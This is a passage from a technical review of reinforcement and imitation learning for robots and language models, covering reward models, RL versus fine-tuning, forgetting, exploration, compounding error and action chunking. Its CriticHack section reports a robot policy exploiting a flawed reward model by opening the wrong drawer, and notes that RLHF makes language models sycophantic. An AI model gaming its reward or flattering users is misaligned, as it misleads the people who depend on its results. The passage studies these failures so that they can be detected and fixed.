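Another way to save robot time is to use progress scores to choose what to imitate. During behaviour cloning, *Large Reward Models* (2026) gave more weight to actions that made progress, and improved on ordinary fine-tuning in all four of its physical robot tasks. This avoids some of the trial and error of reinforcement learning, but can't teach a robot a movement that is missing from the recordings it imitates.

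Models without specialised training can be poor raters. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a policy on a general vision-language model's scores for a nut-assembly task. The scores rose, but the policy never completed the task, because the model kept reporting success too early. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that rewording an instruction can change the score for the same robot behaviour.

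### Opening the wrong drawer

Training a robot with even a specialised reward model can introduce a new mistake while raising the success rate. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used one such model, Robometer, to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Successes rose by 10 percentage points, but so did failures in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead. Training on the simulator's record of task completion increased successes by 14 points and wrong-drawer failures by less than 2.

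The researchers then ran the trained policies on a physical robot, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Simulator's record of completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Robometer, with the other drawers put back | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Luo and colleagues explain this with the exact solution for KL-penalised training, in which each outcome's probability grows exponentially with its reward. Before training, 17% of simulated attempts succeeded, 14% opened the wrong drawer and most of the rest accomplished little. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures, compared with 0.32 across all attempts. If every attempt received the average score for its type and the penalty weight were 0.5, the formula would raise successes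 to about 30% and wrong-drawer failures to about 23%. The measured rates after training were about 27% and 25%.

The usual accuracy test misses the problem. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, because most failures were obvious. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, barely better than guessing. Watching for the fall in true score that Gao and colleagues observed wouldn't reveal the problem either, since success kept rising. In separate experiments that concentrated training on the highest-scoring behaviour, wrong-drawer failures did take over and success fell.

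Unlike in the grasping case, the camera showed clearly which drawer was open. The fault was in how Robometer connected the picture to the instruction. Luo and colleagues note that the same formula has been used to explain sycophancy in language models, where RLHF makes a model more likely to agree with the user.

Their explanation also works as a check before training. A developer labels one batch of the untrained policy's attempts, then looks at whether wrong-object failures score higher than the outcomes they would replace. In a second task, stacking a red cube next to a decoy, the researchers correctly predicted which of three arrangements would make the policy stack the wrong cube more often. The rate rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two. The check needs between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

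To fix the reward, they returned every object not named in the instruction to its original position in the simulator, rendered the pictures again and scored them with Robometer. Attempts that opened the wrong drawer then scored 0.19 on average, below the 0.27 average for all attempts. This fix requires a simulator that tracks every object's position, so it can't directly help a robot that learns entirely in the physical world.

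### Preference optimisation without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) could let robots learn from human preferences without a separate reward model or the practice needed to optimise against it. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026) argues that those two steps limit how well RLHF scales in robotics. But DPO needs pairs of attempts, ideally from the same starting point, so it still requires resets.

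*World Modeling Makes a Better Planner* (2025) collects preference pairs through a tree search that tries different actions and backtracks to earlier states. This suits a simulator, where a program can restore an earlier state. *VLP* (2025) reduces labelling work by training a model to predict which of two robot videos better fits an instruction.

A related method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), needs only a label of good or bad for each attempt rather than a matching pair. This reduces the number of resets and the difficulty of comparing runs that began differently, although a rater can still misjudge a grasp seen from a bad angle.

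*Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts these methods to vision-language-action models and describes two problems with transferring them from language models. The first is a mismatch in token probabilities. In a robot model that divides movements into bins, two different tokens can stand for almost the same movement, so a small change in the arm's path may look like a completely different choice. The second is that a robot's interactions can be irreversible. If a robot drops a glass, a person can label the attempt as bad, but recording a better attempt to pair with it requires another glass.

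## Reinforcement learning after pretraining and its effect on generalisation

Learning from scratch can take an enormous amount of practice because random behaviour rarely earns a reward. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) gives the example of QT-Opt, an early robot system that used more than 580,000 real grasps to learn a policy that only covered grasping.

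Agents trained from scratch tend to be narrow because the reward is the only thing that shapes them. Rewarding a network for winning at Go does not teach it to recognise a cup or follow an instruction. A network can also come to depend on anything that stays constant during training, such as the colour of a table, because depending on it does not change the reward.

A pretrained network already recognises many objects and connects them with words, so reinforcement learning mainly changes how it uses that knowledge. But not every pretrained network is a workable starting point. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, on an arithmetic card game. Every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling answers and the scoring program couldn't extract a solution from them. Reinforcement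 learning worked once supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had fixed the format. But after too much fine-tuning, reinforcement learning couldn't restore the model's performance on unfamiliar rules.

In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model for robots, in a simulator. Fine-tuning the model on 140 demonstrations beforehand halved the amount of reinforcement learning it needed but made little difference to its final performance.

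### Learning from examples or from rewards

Chu and colleagues tested which kind of training copes better with changes to a task. In their card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In their second task, navigating real streets, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use words such as "left" and "slightly right". The prompt always stated the current rules.

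They also tested changes in appearance. They trained the model on black cards and evaluated it on red ones, or trained it on routes in New York and evaluated it on routes in other cities. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned model and used equal computing power.

| Change between training and test | Starting model | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards given as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
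| Card values, cards given as pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Direction words, streets described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Direction words, streets shown in pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Red cards instead of black | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| New cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The rows for direction words give the share of correct steps, not completed routes. The fine-tuned model's score of 1.3% suggests that it kept answering with compass directions even though the prompt no longer allowed them.

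Reinforcement learning did better in every row, but its gains on the new card values were small and depended on a verifier, a program that checked each answer and let the model try again. With the same computing budget, reinforcement learning improved the score under new rules by only 0.48 percentage points with one check per problem, compared with 5.99 points with ten. So the model benefited from feedback on its mistakes as well as from the reward.

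The choice of fine-tuning examples also affects generalisation. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on answers from a stronger model sometimes matches or beats reinforcement learning, and it proposes filtering the examples to close the gap in generalisation.

### The same comparison on a simulated robot arm

Liu, Gao and colleagues ran a similar comparison with OpenVLA on one task, putting an object on a plate. They varied the tables, objects and positions during training. For supervised fine-tuning, they used 16,000 demonstrations from a motion-planning program, because adding more no longer helped. For reinforcement learning, they used PPO with a small reward for holding the right object and a larger one for placing it. The last two columns below show each success rate divided by the same model's success rate under training conditions.

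| Test condition | SFT | Reinforcement learning | Share kept, SFT | Share kept, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 78.1% | 93.8% | | |
| Unseen table | 71.9% | 84.4% | 92% | 90% |
| Heavy image noise | 50.5% | 66.7% | 65% | 71% |
| Unseen receptacle | 61.5% | 75.0% | 79% | 80% |
| Unseen object | 45.3% | 71.4% | 58% | 76% |
| New starting pose for the arm | 33.9% | 79.7% | 43% | 85% |
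| Object moved during the attempt | 28.6% | 74.5% | 37% | 79% |

The paper calls the two methods comparable under training conditions, but its detailed results show a gap of almost 16 points. Much of the advantage on new tables and receptacles was therefore already present under training conditions. The clearest difference in generalisation appeared when the object moved. The fine-tuned model continued towards the old position, whereas the other model corrected itself.

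The gap has a fairly ordinary explanation. The planner's demonstrations probably never showed a missed grasp or an object that had moved, while reinforcement learning took the arm through a much wider range of positions. Demonstrations that included recoveries might have narrowed the gap, but Liu, Gao and colleagues didn't test this, and they ran all their experiments in simulation.

Reinforcement learning does not always broaden what a robot model can do. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports that after PPO training in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, the standard π0.5 model stayed within four points of its starting score on all of the paper's "Swap" and "Task" tests of generalisation. The reward covered only the training instructions and scenes. Liu, Gao and colleagues deliberately varied their training instructions and scenes, which may account for the different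 results.

They also found that DPO and GRPO, two algorithms popular for language models, didn't transfer well. PPO beat both, even when every attempt in a GRPO group began from the same state. They suspect that GRPO's comparisons become unstable when each action changes the scene for the next one.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

A model that learns a new task may get worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and trained OpenVLA, a robot model, to pick up a can in a simulator. They tested the language model on unrelated benchmarks and OpenVLA on opening and closing drawers. For each training method, they trained dozens of models with different settings to compare forgetting at equal performance on the new task.

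Reinforcement learning left the model's earlier abilities nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but weakened those abilities much more, especially in mathematics. The reinforcement learning used no KL penalty, so an explicit constraint keeping the model close to its original behaviour can't explain the difference.

Shenfeld and colleagues trace it to where the training outputs come from:

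$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}}=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\log\pi(y\mid x)],\qquad L_{\mathrm{RL}}=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[A(x,y)\log\pi(y\mid x)]$$

In the first formula, the output y comes from a fixed dataset. In the second, the model generates y, which is called on-policy training. A is the advantage, which is positive for outputs that score above average and negative for those that score below. On-policy training mostly redistributes probability among outputs the model already produces, while training on a fixed dataset can pull the model towards outputs it would almost never have produced.

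In a small experiment with handwritten digits, a network had to classify each image as even or odd by naming a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for an even image. Suppose it sees a 4 and usually answers "4" but sometimes "7". Reinforcement learning only needs to make "7" less likely. If the supervised label for every even image is "2", fine-tuning has to change nearly all the answers, even though "2" is no more correct than "4".

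The KL divergence from the original network, measured only on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this experiment and 71% in the language models. The researchers then worked out which correct labels would change the network least. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Training on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched the results of reinforcement learning itself.

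So a dataset that requires small changes can provide the same protection. However, the evidence for robots is limited to one new task and a few drawer tests in simulation.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

If on-policy training mostly redistributes probability, it may not add abilities at all. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each independent attempt,

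$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems. Training makes the model much better at the first but removes a rare success on the second.

| | Problem 1, one attempt | Problem 2, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model looks almost three times as good as the base model when each gets one attempt, and much worse when each gets 128. Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better with few attempts, but the models they started from overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

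Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On one set of 25 school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24, and the trained model to 23. The base models also already gave a reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

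These results fit the exact solution for KL-penalised training, which can only reweight what the starting model already does. They don't show that reinforcement learning can never add an ability. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that longer training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might produce new strategies, as reinforcement learning has done in Go. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes the limit, claiming that reinforcement learning with a curriculum that controls the order of the training problems can take a model beyond its base model's abilities.

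The dispute also depends on what counts as an ability. A model that finds a proof once in a thousand attempts is already useful if a program can check proofs, because someone can run the model a thousand times. But a robot that carries a glass safely once in a thousand attempts can't carry glasses in any useful sense. Engineers who work on robots mostly want to turn rare successes into dependable ones.

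### Language models that stop exploring

Yue and colleagues propose better exploration as one remedy, but language models can explore poorly even in very simple settings. In *LLMs Are Greedy Agents* (ICLR 2026), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 2 models a row of buttons with different average payoffs. A model had 50 presses to earn as much as it could, so it needed to try enough buttons before settling on one.

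The models usually settled too early on the best button they had found so far, which the researchers call greediness. With ten buttons, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried about 65% of them, and the 2-billion-parameter model tried 40%. When the researchers stopped the models from reasoning in writing before choosing, all three tried only about 25%.

The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever button appeared most often in its history, even if the payoff was low. It did so in 96% of cases, compared with 14% for the largest model. Schmied and colleagues suggest that this frequency bias may come from supervised pretraining, since small policies trained by behaviour cloning show a similar bias.

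A third test measured how often the largest model acted on its own correct calculations. The researchers asked it to use the upper confidence bound algorithm, which adds a bonus to each button's average payoff. The bonus is larger for buttons the player has tried less, so the algorithm keeps checking uncertain options. The model's written calculations identified the right button in almost 90% of steps. In those steps, it pressed the greedy choice 64% of the time and the right button about 24% of the time.

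Reinforcement learning improved exploration, but not enough: it raised the smallest model's coverage of the ten buttons by 12 percentage points, although coverage fell at first and recovered only later in training. Adding a reward of 1 for pressing an untried button raised coverage from about 50% to 70%. The models also did much better when the procedure made them try every button once at the start, which shows they could use information well once they had it.

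Supervised fine-tuning worked best here. A small model trained on 32,000 expert runs performed about as well as the algorithm it was copying. This doesn't contradict Chu and colleagues, because Schmied and colleagues tested the model on the same kind of game as the examples, without changing the rules. They expect their findings to hold for larger models, but they tested only small and medium ones, and newer models may explore better.

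### Robots that learn from their own attempts

Physical Intelligence has applied reinforcement learning to a large pretrained model on physical robots. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called RECAP, which alternates between practice and retraining. The robot attempts a task, people record whether it succeeded, and an operator sometimes takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.

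A second network, the value function, learns to predict how much longer the robot will take to finish. The reward is −1 for every step, 0 for finishing successfully and a large penalty for failing. The researchers then estimate each action's advantage from what happened over the next N steps:

$$A(o_t,a_t)=\sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1}r_{t'}+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

Suppose the network predicts 100 more steps, and 10 steps later it predicts 80. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, because the robot is ten steps ahead of the first prediction. The researchers label an action "positive" if its advantage is above a threshold and "negative" otherwise. They train the robot's policy to imitate every recorded action, with the action's label as part of the input, and set this label to "positive" when the robot works.

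This resembles asking Decision Transformer for a high total reward, but luck distorts the result less. In the earlier cup example, asking for a high total reward always led to a snatch instead of a slow lift. If the recordings contain both actions equally often and the threshold is zero, all the slow lifts are positive but only half the snatches are. A policy asked for a positive action therefore lifts slowly two-thirds of the time.

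The researchers chose this method partly because PPO, a standard technique for language models, was hard to use. PPO needs the probability of each action, but their robot model generates continuous movements by flow matching, which gradually turns random noise into a movement and doesn't provide a convenient probability. They tried an approximate version of PPO on the same recordings, and it performed far worse than RECAP. Liu, Gao and colleagues had more success with PPO, but their model chose from discrete actions and could gather new experience in a simulator after every update.

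The table gives the company's own results. Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour, and the baseline is a version already fine-tuned on demonstrations of the task.

| Task | Practice on the robot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 2 rounds of 300 attempts | Throughput up by 50%, success above 90% |
| Assembling boxes | 2 rounds of 960 attempts, 360 of them with human corrections | Throughput doubled |
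| Folding a shirt with the collar facing up | 2 rounds of 600 attempts | 97% success |
| Folding varied laundry; making espresso | Own attempts and human corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |

The T-shirt and collar results involved no human corrections, so they are the best evidence that the robots learned from their own attempts. Box assembly got slower after the first round and improved only after the second. The robots made a few hundred or a couple of thousand attempts, far fewer than QT-Opt's 580,000 grasps, but they were improving a skill they already had, while QT-Opt's robots learned theirs from scratch.

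### What practice requires of a robot

In both language and robotics, reinforcement learning works best at strengthening something the model can already do. Behaviour that the model lacks is easier to supply from outside. A language model can learn it from a stronger model's solutions, while Amin and colleagues used an operator's corrections to teach it to their robots. They found the corrections useful for fixing large mistakes but not for details such as speed, which improved through the robot's own practice.

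The time and labour needed for each attempt are very different, though. In the collar test, an attempt could last up to 200 seconds, so 1,200 attempts could take 67 hours of robot time, not counting the time to lay out the shirt again. People also had to judge each result. Amin and colleagues list labelling, corrections and resets as the main reasons their system isn't fully autonomous.

Because attempts are so hard to collect, RECAP reuses all its earlier recordings, including demonstrations and attempts by older versions of the policy. This reduces the amount of new practice needed, but the training is no longer strictly on-policy, which Shenfeld and colleagues credit with preventing forgetting. However, the robot researchers restart from the original pretrained model before each round of retraining, which they found useful for avoiding drift. Their tests measured performance on the practised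 task, so they don't show how much of its other skills the model kept.

Exploration is also harder to fix on a robot. Amin and colleagues call their exploration "largely greedy" because it relies on randomness in the policy and on people to show the robot anything new. That is enough when the pretrained policy already does something sensible, but it wouldn't have found the missing route to the right jumppad. A bonus for untried actions helped Gemma 2 because pressing a bad button loses only a few points. In a kitchen, the same bonus could encourage a robot to do damage, such as pushing a glass off the table.

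## Error accumulation when a model acts on its own outputs

During behaviour cloning, the network trains only on situations the demonstrator reached, but in use its own actions determine its next input. If a cloned driver drifts towards the edge of the road, the camera shows views that are rare in a good driver's recordings, which makes another mistake more likely. Researchers call this growth of small mistakes compounding error, and it is the main theoretical objection to training agents by imitation. It also applies to language models, which train on text people wrote but then continue text of their own.

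### The quadratic bound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic result. Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average probability that the cloned policy π chooses a different action from the expert π* in the situations the expert encounters. If J is the expected total cost, then

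$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

As long as the policy agrees with the expert, the two follow the same path. The probability that they disagree somewhere in T steps is at most Tε, the sum of the probabilities at each step. After the first disagreement, the policy may be in a situation where nobody has measured its error rate. In the worst case it incurs the maximum loss of 1 at every remaining step, for a total of at most T. Multiplying Tε by T gives the bound, T²ε.

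A policy with an error rate of 0.1% can lose up to 10 points on a 100-step task and up to 40 on a task twice as long. If each mistake affected only the step where it happened, the losses would be 0.1 and 0.2.

Some problems produce quadratic growth. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Matti Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. If the program is wrong 1% of the time when it receives the correct previous item, it makes about 1 mistake in 100 steps. When it has to use its own predictions instead, his formula gives about 29 mistakes, because one mistake throws off the predictions that follow.

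### Asking the expert along the way

Ross and colleagues propose an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation), which starts with ordinary behaviour cloning. The learned policy then attempts the task, and the expert labels each situation the policy reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The algorithm adds these labelled situations to the earlier data, retrains the policy on everything and repeats the cycle.

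The training data now include the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to. Let ε be the error rate in those situations, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon$$

The bound can be derived by starting with the expert in control of all T steps and handing them to the policy one at a time. Each handover raises the total cost by at most u times the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert at that step. After T handovers, the policy controls every step and the total cost has risen by at most uTε.

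If the expert can recover from any single mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the loss grows in proportion to T. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, as when a robot drops a glass, u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again.

The guarantee for DAgger also needs enough rounds of training, an expert who can label any situation, and a policy that can imitate the expert well on all the collected data. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, but neural network losses generally aren't.

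The researchers tested DAgger in the racing game *Super Tux Kart*, on a track that floats in space. A person supplied the correct steering, and a linear controller learned to steer from 25 by 19 pixel images. With plain cloning, extra laps didn't help because good laps are nearly identical and contain few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart had stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about one lap each.

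In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger added examples of Mario standing next to an obstacle, and the policy learned to get unstuck. Jelley and colleagues' agents without pretraining failed in much the same way, repeatedly running into a wall.

DAgger produced a much smaller gain, from 83.6% to 85.5% accuracy, when the program read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess for each letter to help identify the next. The program always had an image of the current letter, so a wrong guess could affect the next one only slightly.

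### LeCun's argument about language models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has made a stark version of the objection to language models in talks since 2023. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the response outside the set of correct answers. A response of n tokens is then correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

If e is 1%, this gives 37% for 100 tokens and 0.7% for 500. LeCun concludes that generating text one token at a time can't be made reliable without a major redesign.

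The formula assumes that every token carries the same independent risk of error and that no error can be corrected. The usual reply is that a model can often correct errors in its text. For example, a model that gets a sum wrong can check it, point out the mistake and still finish with the right answer.

Suppose a model goes wrong with probability e at each token and, once wrong, gets back on track with probability c at each token. As the response gets longer, the probability that the model is off track at any given point levels off at e/(e + c). If e is 1% and c is 10%, that is about 9%. If c is zero, the model eventually goes wrong and stays wrong, as LeCun predicts.

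So the disagreement is largely about the size of c, which depends on the model and the task. A model may not detect its mistake, and may even build on it. Outside checks help, as they did in Chu and colleagues' card game. But when a model deletes a file or moves a robot, detecting the mistake may not be enough to undo it.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that behavior cloning can do better than the quadratic bound even if the policy never recovers from a mistake. The argument depends on how mistakes are spread across runs.

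Consider two policies that each disagree with the expert in 1% of steps, on a task of 100 steps. The first disagrees at every step in 1% of its runs and never in the rest. The second makes its mistakes at random, so about 63% of its runs contain at least one. The quadratic bound allows both to lose 100 points, the most possible, but the first can lose at most 1 point on average. This tighter limit depends on p, the probability that a run contains any disagreement. If the total reward always lies between 0 and R, the expected loss is at most Rp.

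Recordings of an expert can directly reveal that a policy disagrees with the expert in many runs. Suppose the expert and the candidate policies are deterministic. A candidate that would disagree with the expert at least once in a fraction p of runs matches all n recorded runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and 1,000 recordings, that is about 0.004%. For a given p, this probability doesn't depend on the length of a run. The value of p is also the same whether the expert or the policy is in control, because both follow the same path until they first disagree, so there is no extra penalty when the policy acts for itself.

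Foster and colleagues prove a general version for the logarithmic loss that pretraining and behaviour cloning share. If J now stands for expected reward instead of cost, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The older bound for cloning has an extra factor of T.

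The result requires the candidates to include the expert's own policy. The policy must also use the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does, because otherwise log |Π| grows with T. Finally, the total reward must stay within a fixed range. If every step can earn up to 1 point, R equals T and the loss grows in proportion to T, which is still much better than quadratic growth.

This version also assumes a deterministic expert, but people rarely write the same text twice. If the expert acts at random and the total reward is bounded, the loss can still be independent of length, but halving it can take four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. If every step earns a reward, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of T.

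Foster and colleagues also prove that, under their conditions, no method that queries the expert can do better than cloning for every set of candidate policies. The kart experiment is consistent with this result. A linear controller almost certainly couldn't reproduce a person's steering exactly, so the candidate policies in that experiment didn't include the expert. Foster and colleagues say that querying the expert can help in such cases.

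Researchers cloned experts trained by reinforcement learning on a simulated walking robot and on the Atari game *BeamRider*. After they put total rewards on a common scale, longer tasks didn't increase the loss. In simplified tests of text generation, performance was largely independent of length, although the researchers describe these results as more nuanced.

### Why continuous actions are different

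A language model can choose exactly the same token as the expert, but a robot arm almost never makes exactly the same movement. If the expert turns a joint by 10 degrees and the policy turns it by 10.001, this counts as a disagreement. For continuous movements, p is therefore close to 1 even for an excellent policy, and the bound Rp is too loose to be useful.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a program given n exact examples of a function that doesn't change too abruptly can reduce its average error to about 1/n, but that for some such functions its probability of predicting the exact value remains zero. Dividing continuous movements into bins makes exact agreement possible, but rounding each movement to the nearest bin introduces its own error, which can also grow.

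They then prove that errors can grow exponentially even in systems that look safe. Their main theorem concerns stable systems, in which the effect of a small disturbance dies away exponentially, both without control input and under the expert's control. The expert is deterministic and reacts smoothly, so a small change in the situation changes its action only slightly.

The learner doesn't know how the system responds to actions and can't practise on it. The learned policy must also be "simple", which means that it reacts smoothly, uses only the current state, and adds no randomness that depends on that state. Under these restrictions, some problems have an error in use of at least

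$$C\,\min\{1.05^{\,T}\varepsilon_n,\ \text{a fixed ceiling}\}$$

where $\varepsilon_n$ is an error that a good learner can achieve on the expert's own situations, and C is a constant. This holds however the learner uses the recordings, so it also applies to offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data and may even know the reward.

The table includes the paper's related results. The first three rows describe what happens in the hardest problems of each kind.

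| System | Learned policy | Error in use |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Simple | Grows exponentially, up to a ceiling |
| Stable | Smooth on average, with more general randomness | Can still grow exponentially, but to a lower ceiling, and large errors are rare |
| Stable only with the expert in control | Any policy learned from the expert's recordings alone | Grows exponentially, at least doubling each step up to a ceiling |
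| Stable with the expert in control, and recordings that cover the surrounding situations well | Smooth and deterministic | Grows at most in proportion to T |

The proof of the main theorem uses two imaginary machines whose recordings look the same. The recordings never show a deviation in one particular direction, so the learner has to guess how to react to it. Let a be the strength of that reaction. If the policy otherwise reproduces the recordings, each step multiplies the deviation by 1 + μ + a on one machine and by −1 + μ/4 + a on the other, where μ is a small positive number. The multipliers differ by 2 + 3μ/4 for any a, so at least one has an absolute value of 1 + 3μ/8 or more. With μ = 1/8, the deviation on that machine grows by at least about 4.7% per step.

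Leaving the controls alone would be safe on both machines but wouldn't reproduce the expert's actions. Reproducing those actions cancels an interaction between two directions of movement that had kept one of the machines stable.

Suppose a policy's first mistake leaves a robot's gripper 1 mm out of place, and the error grows by 5% per step. After 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten actions per second, the error is 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 131 times as large, or just over 13 cm. Collecting more recordings is an inefficient way to reduce this error. If the initial error shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings, offsetting 100 steps of growth would take about 17,000 times as many.

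The 5% figure comes from a problem constructed for the proof, not from robot measurements. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also used continuous actions, but it performed no worse on longer tasks. The theorem shows that imitating the expert well on the expert's own path doesn't guarantee good performance, but not how often real tasks fail this way.

When Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on their difficult system, the policies' error when acting rose during training, while their loss on held-out recordings fell. Random actions did better than every learned policy because the system was stable and damped their effects. This supports the complaint by Agibot's Luo Jianlan that a falling loss is an unreliable guide to a robot's performance.

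### Action chunking

With action chunking, a policy predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several of them before observing the situation again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that this can prevent errors from growing exponentially in a stable system, even though it seems riskier than checking at every step.

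A policy's reactions can make an error grow. Suppose an undisturbed error shrinks by 10% per step, but the policy's reaction to each new observation doubles it. If the policy observes at every step, the error is multiplied by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 each time. If it observes every eight steps, the error is multiplied by 0.9⁸ × 2, or about 0.86, so it shrinks. Seven steps are enough in this simplified example. In the theorem, the number of steps needed between observations grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system and the policy. With that spacing, the error in use is at most a constant times the error on the recordings, however long the task is.

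The theorem requires the system to be stable without feedback from the policy. It also assumes that each chunk comes from a policy that would stabilise some model of the system, possibly an inaccurate one. Many robot arms approximately meet the stability requirement because the policy specifies only where the hand should go, while a fast conventional controller moves the joints and corrects small deviations. Language models that write programs for robots also usually leave the direct motor commands to conventional controllers.

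Zhang and colleagues first tested chunking on a system built like the imaginary machines, using 100 recordings of 64 steps each. They trained policies with chunks of 1 to 16 actions, all with a training error of at most one in a million. Errors still grew exponentially when a policy observed the system at every step, and chunking reduced this growth.

They then simulated a robot arm hanging up a tool, a difficult task from the robomimic benchmark. Carrying out slightly longer chunks of actions greatly increased the success rate. Predicting long sequences but using only the first action helped much less, so the benefit came mainly from carrying out several actions before looking again. Very long chunks reduced success, since 32 actions at 20 per second leave the robot without feedback for about a second and a half.

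In these experiments, the policy received the full state and the demonstrator was deterministic. Chunking therefore can't have worked by helping with hidden information or with demonstrators who use several strategies, as some researchers think it does. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with no stabilising controller, chunking made performance far worse.

### Noisy demonstrations

For systems that aren't stable by themselves, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the expert's actions in some of the recordings before the robot carries them out, but recording the actions the expert intended. The recordings then show how the expert responds to small deviations. These deviations grow most in the directions where the policy's mistakes would also grow most, so those directions get the most examples.

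The theorem for this method requires a smooth system, smooth policies and an expert who can recover from disturbances. When half the recordings contain noise, the policy's error when it runs is at most proportional to T times its error on the combined recordings. The undisturbed half matters because disturbed runs alone may never include the exact path that the policy should follow.

On HalfCheetah, adding noise to the demonstrations greatly improved results and worked about as well as DAgger, although the researchers collected all the data before training any policy. Recording the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones made imitation fail badly. On a simulated humanoid, noisy demonstrations were more reliable than methods that collect data over several rounds.

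Too much noise makes the humanoid fall, so the researchers chose the highest noise level at which recordings still kept about 80% of their possible steps. A simulator can start the next run after a fall, but a fall could damage a physical robot. Zhang and colleagues also warn that uniform random noise may not suit highly dexterous robots. The human corrections in Amin and colleagues' RECAP method are another source of recoveries, closer to DAgger, but they require an operator to watch the robot.

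### Treating an action as evidence

An imitator can also go wrong even when it has copied the expert's choices as accurately as its information allows. *Shaking the Foundations* (Ortega et al., DeepMind, 2021) describes this problem and calls the resulting false beliefs "delusions".

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door. An expert knows where it is and always chooses that door. An imitator learns from recordings of these choices but isn't told where the prize is. Half the recorded choices are left and half are right, so the best the imitator can do is choose each door with probability 0.5.

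Now suppose it happens to choose the left door. In every recording with that choice, the prize was on the left. If the model treats its own choice like any other part of the recorded sequence, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{prize left}\mid\text{chose left})=\frac{1\times 0.5}{0.5}=1$$

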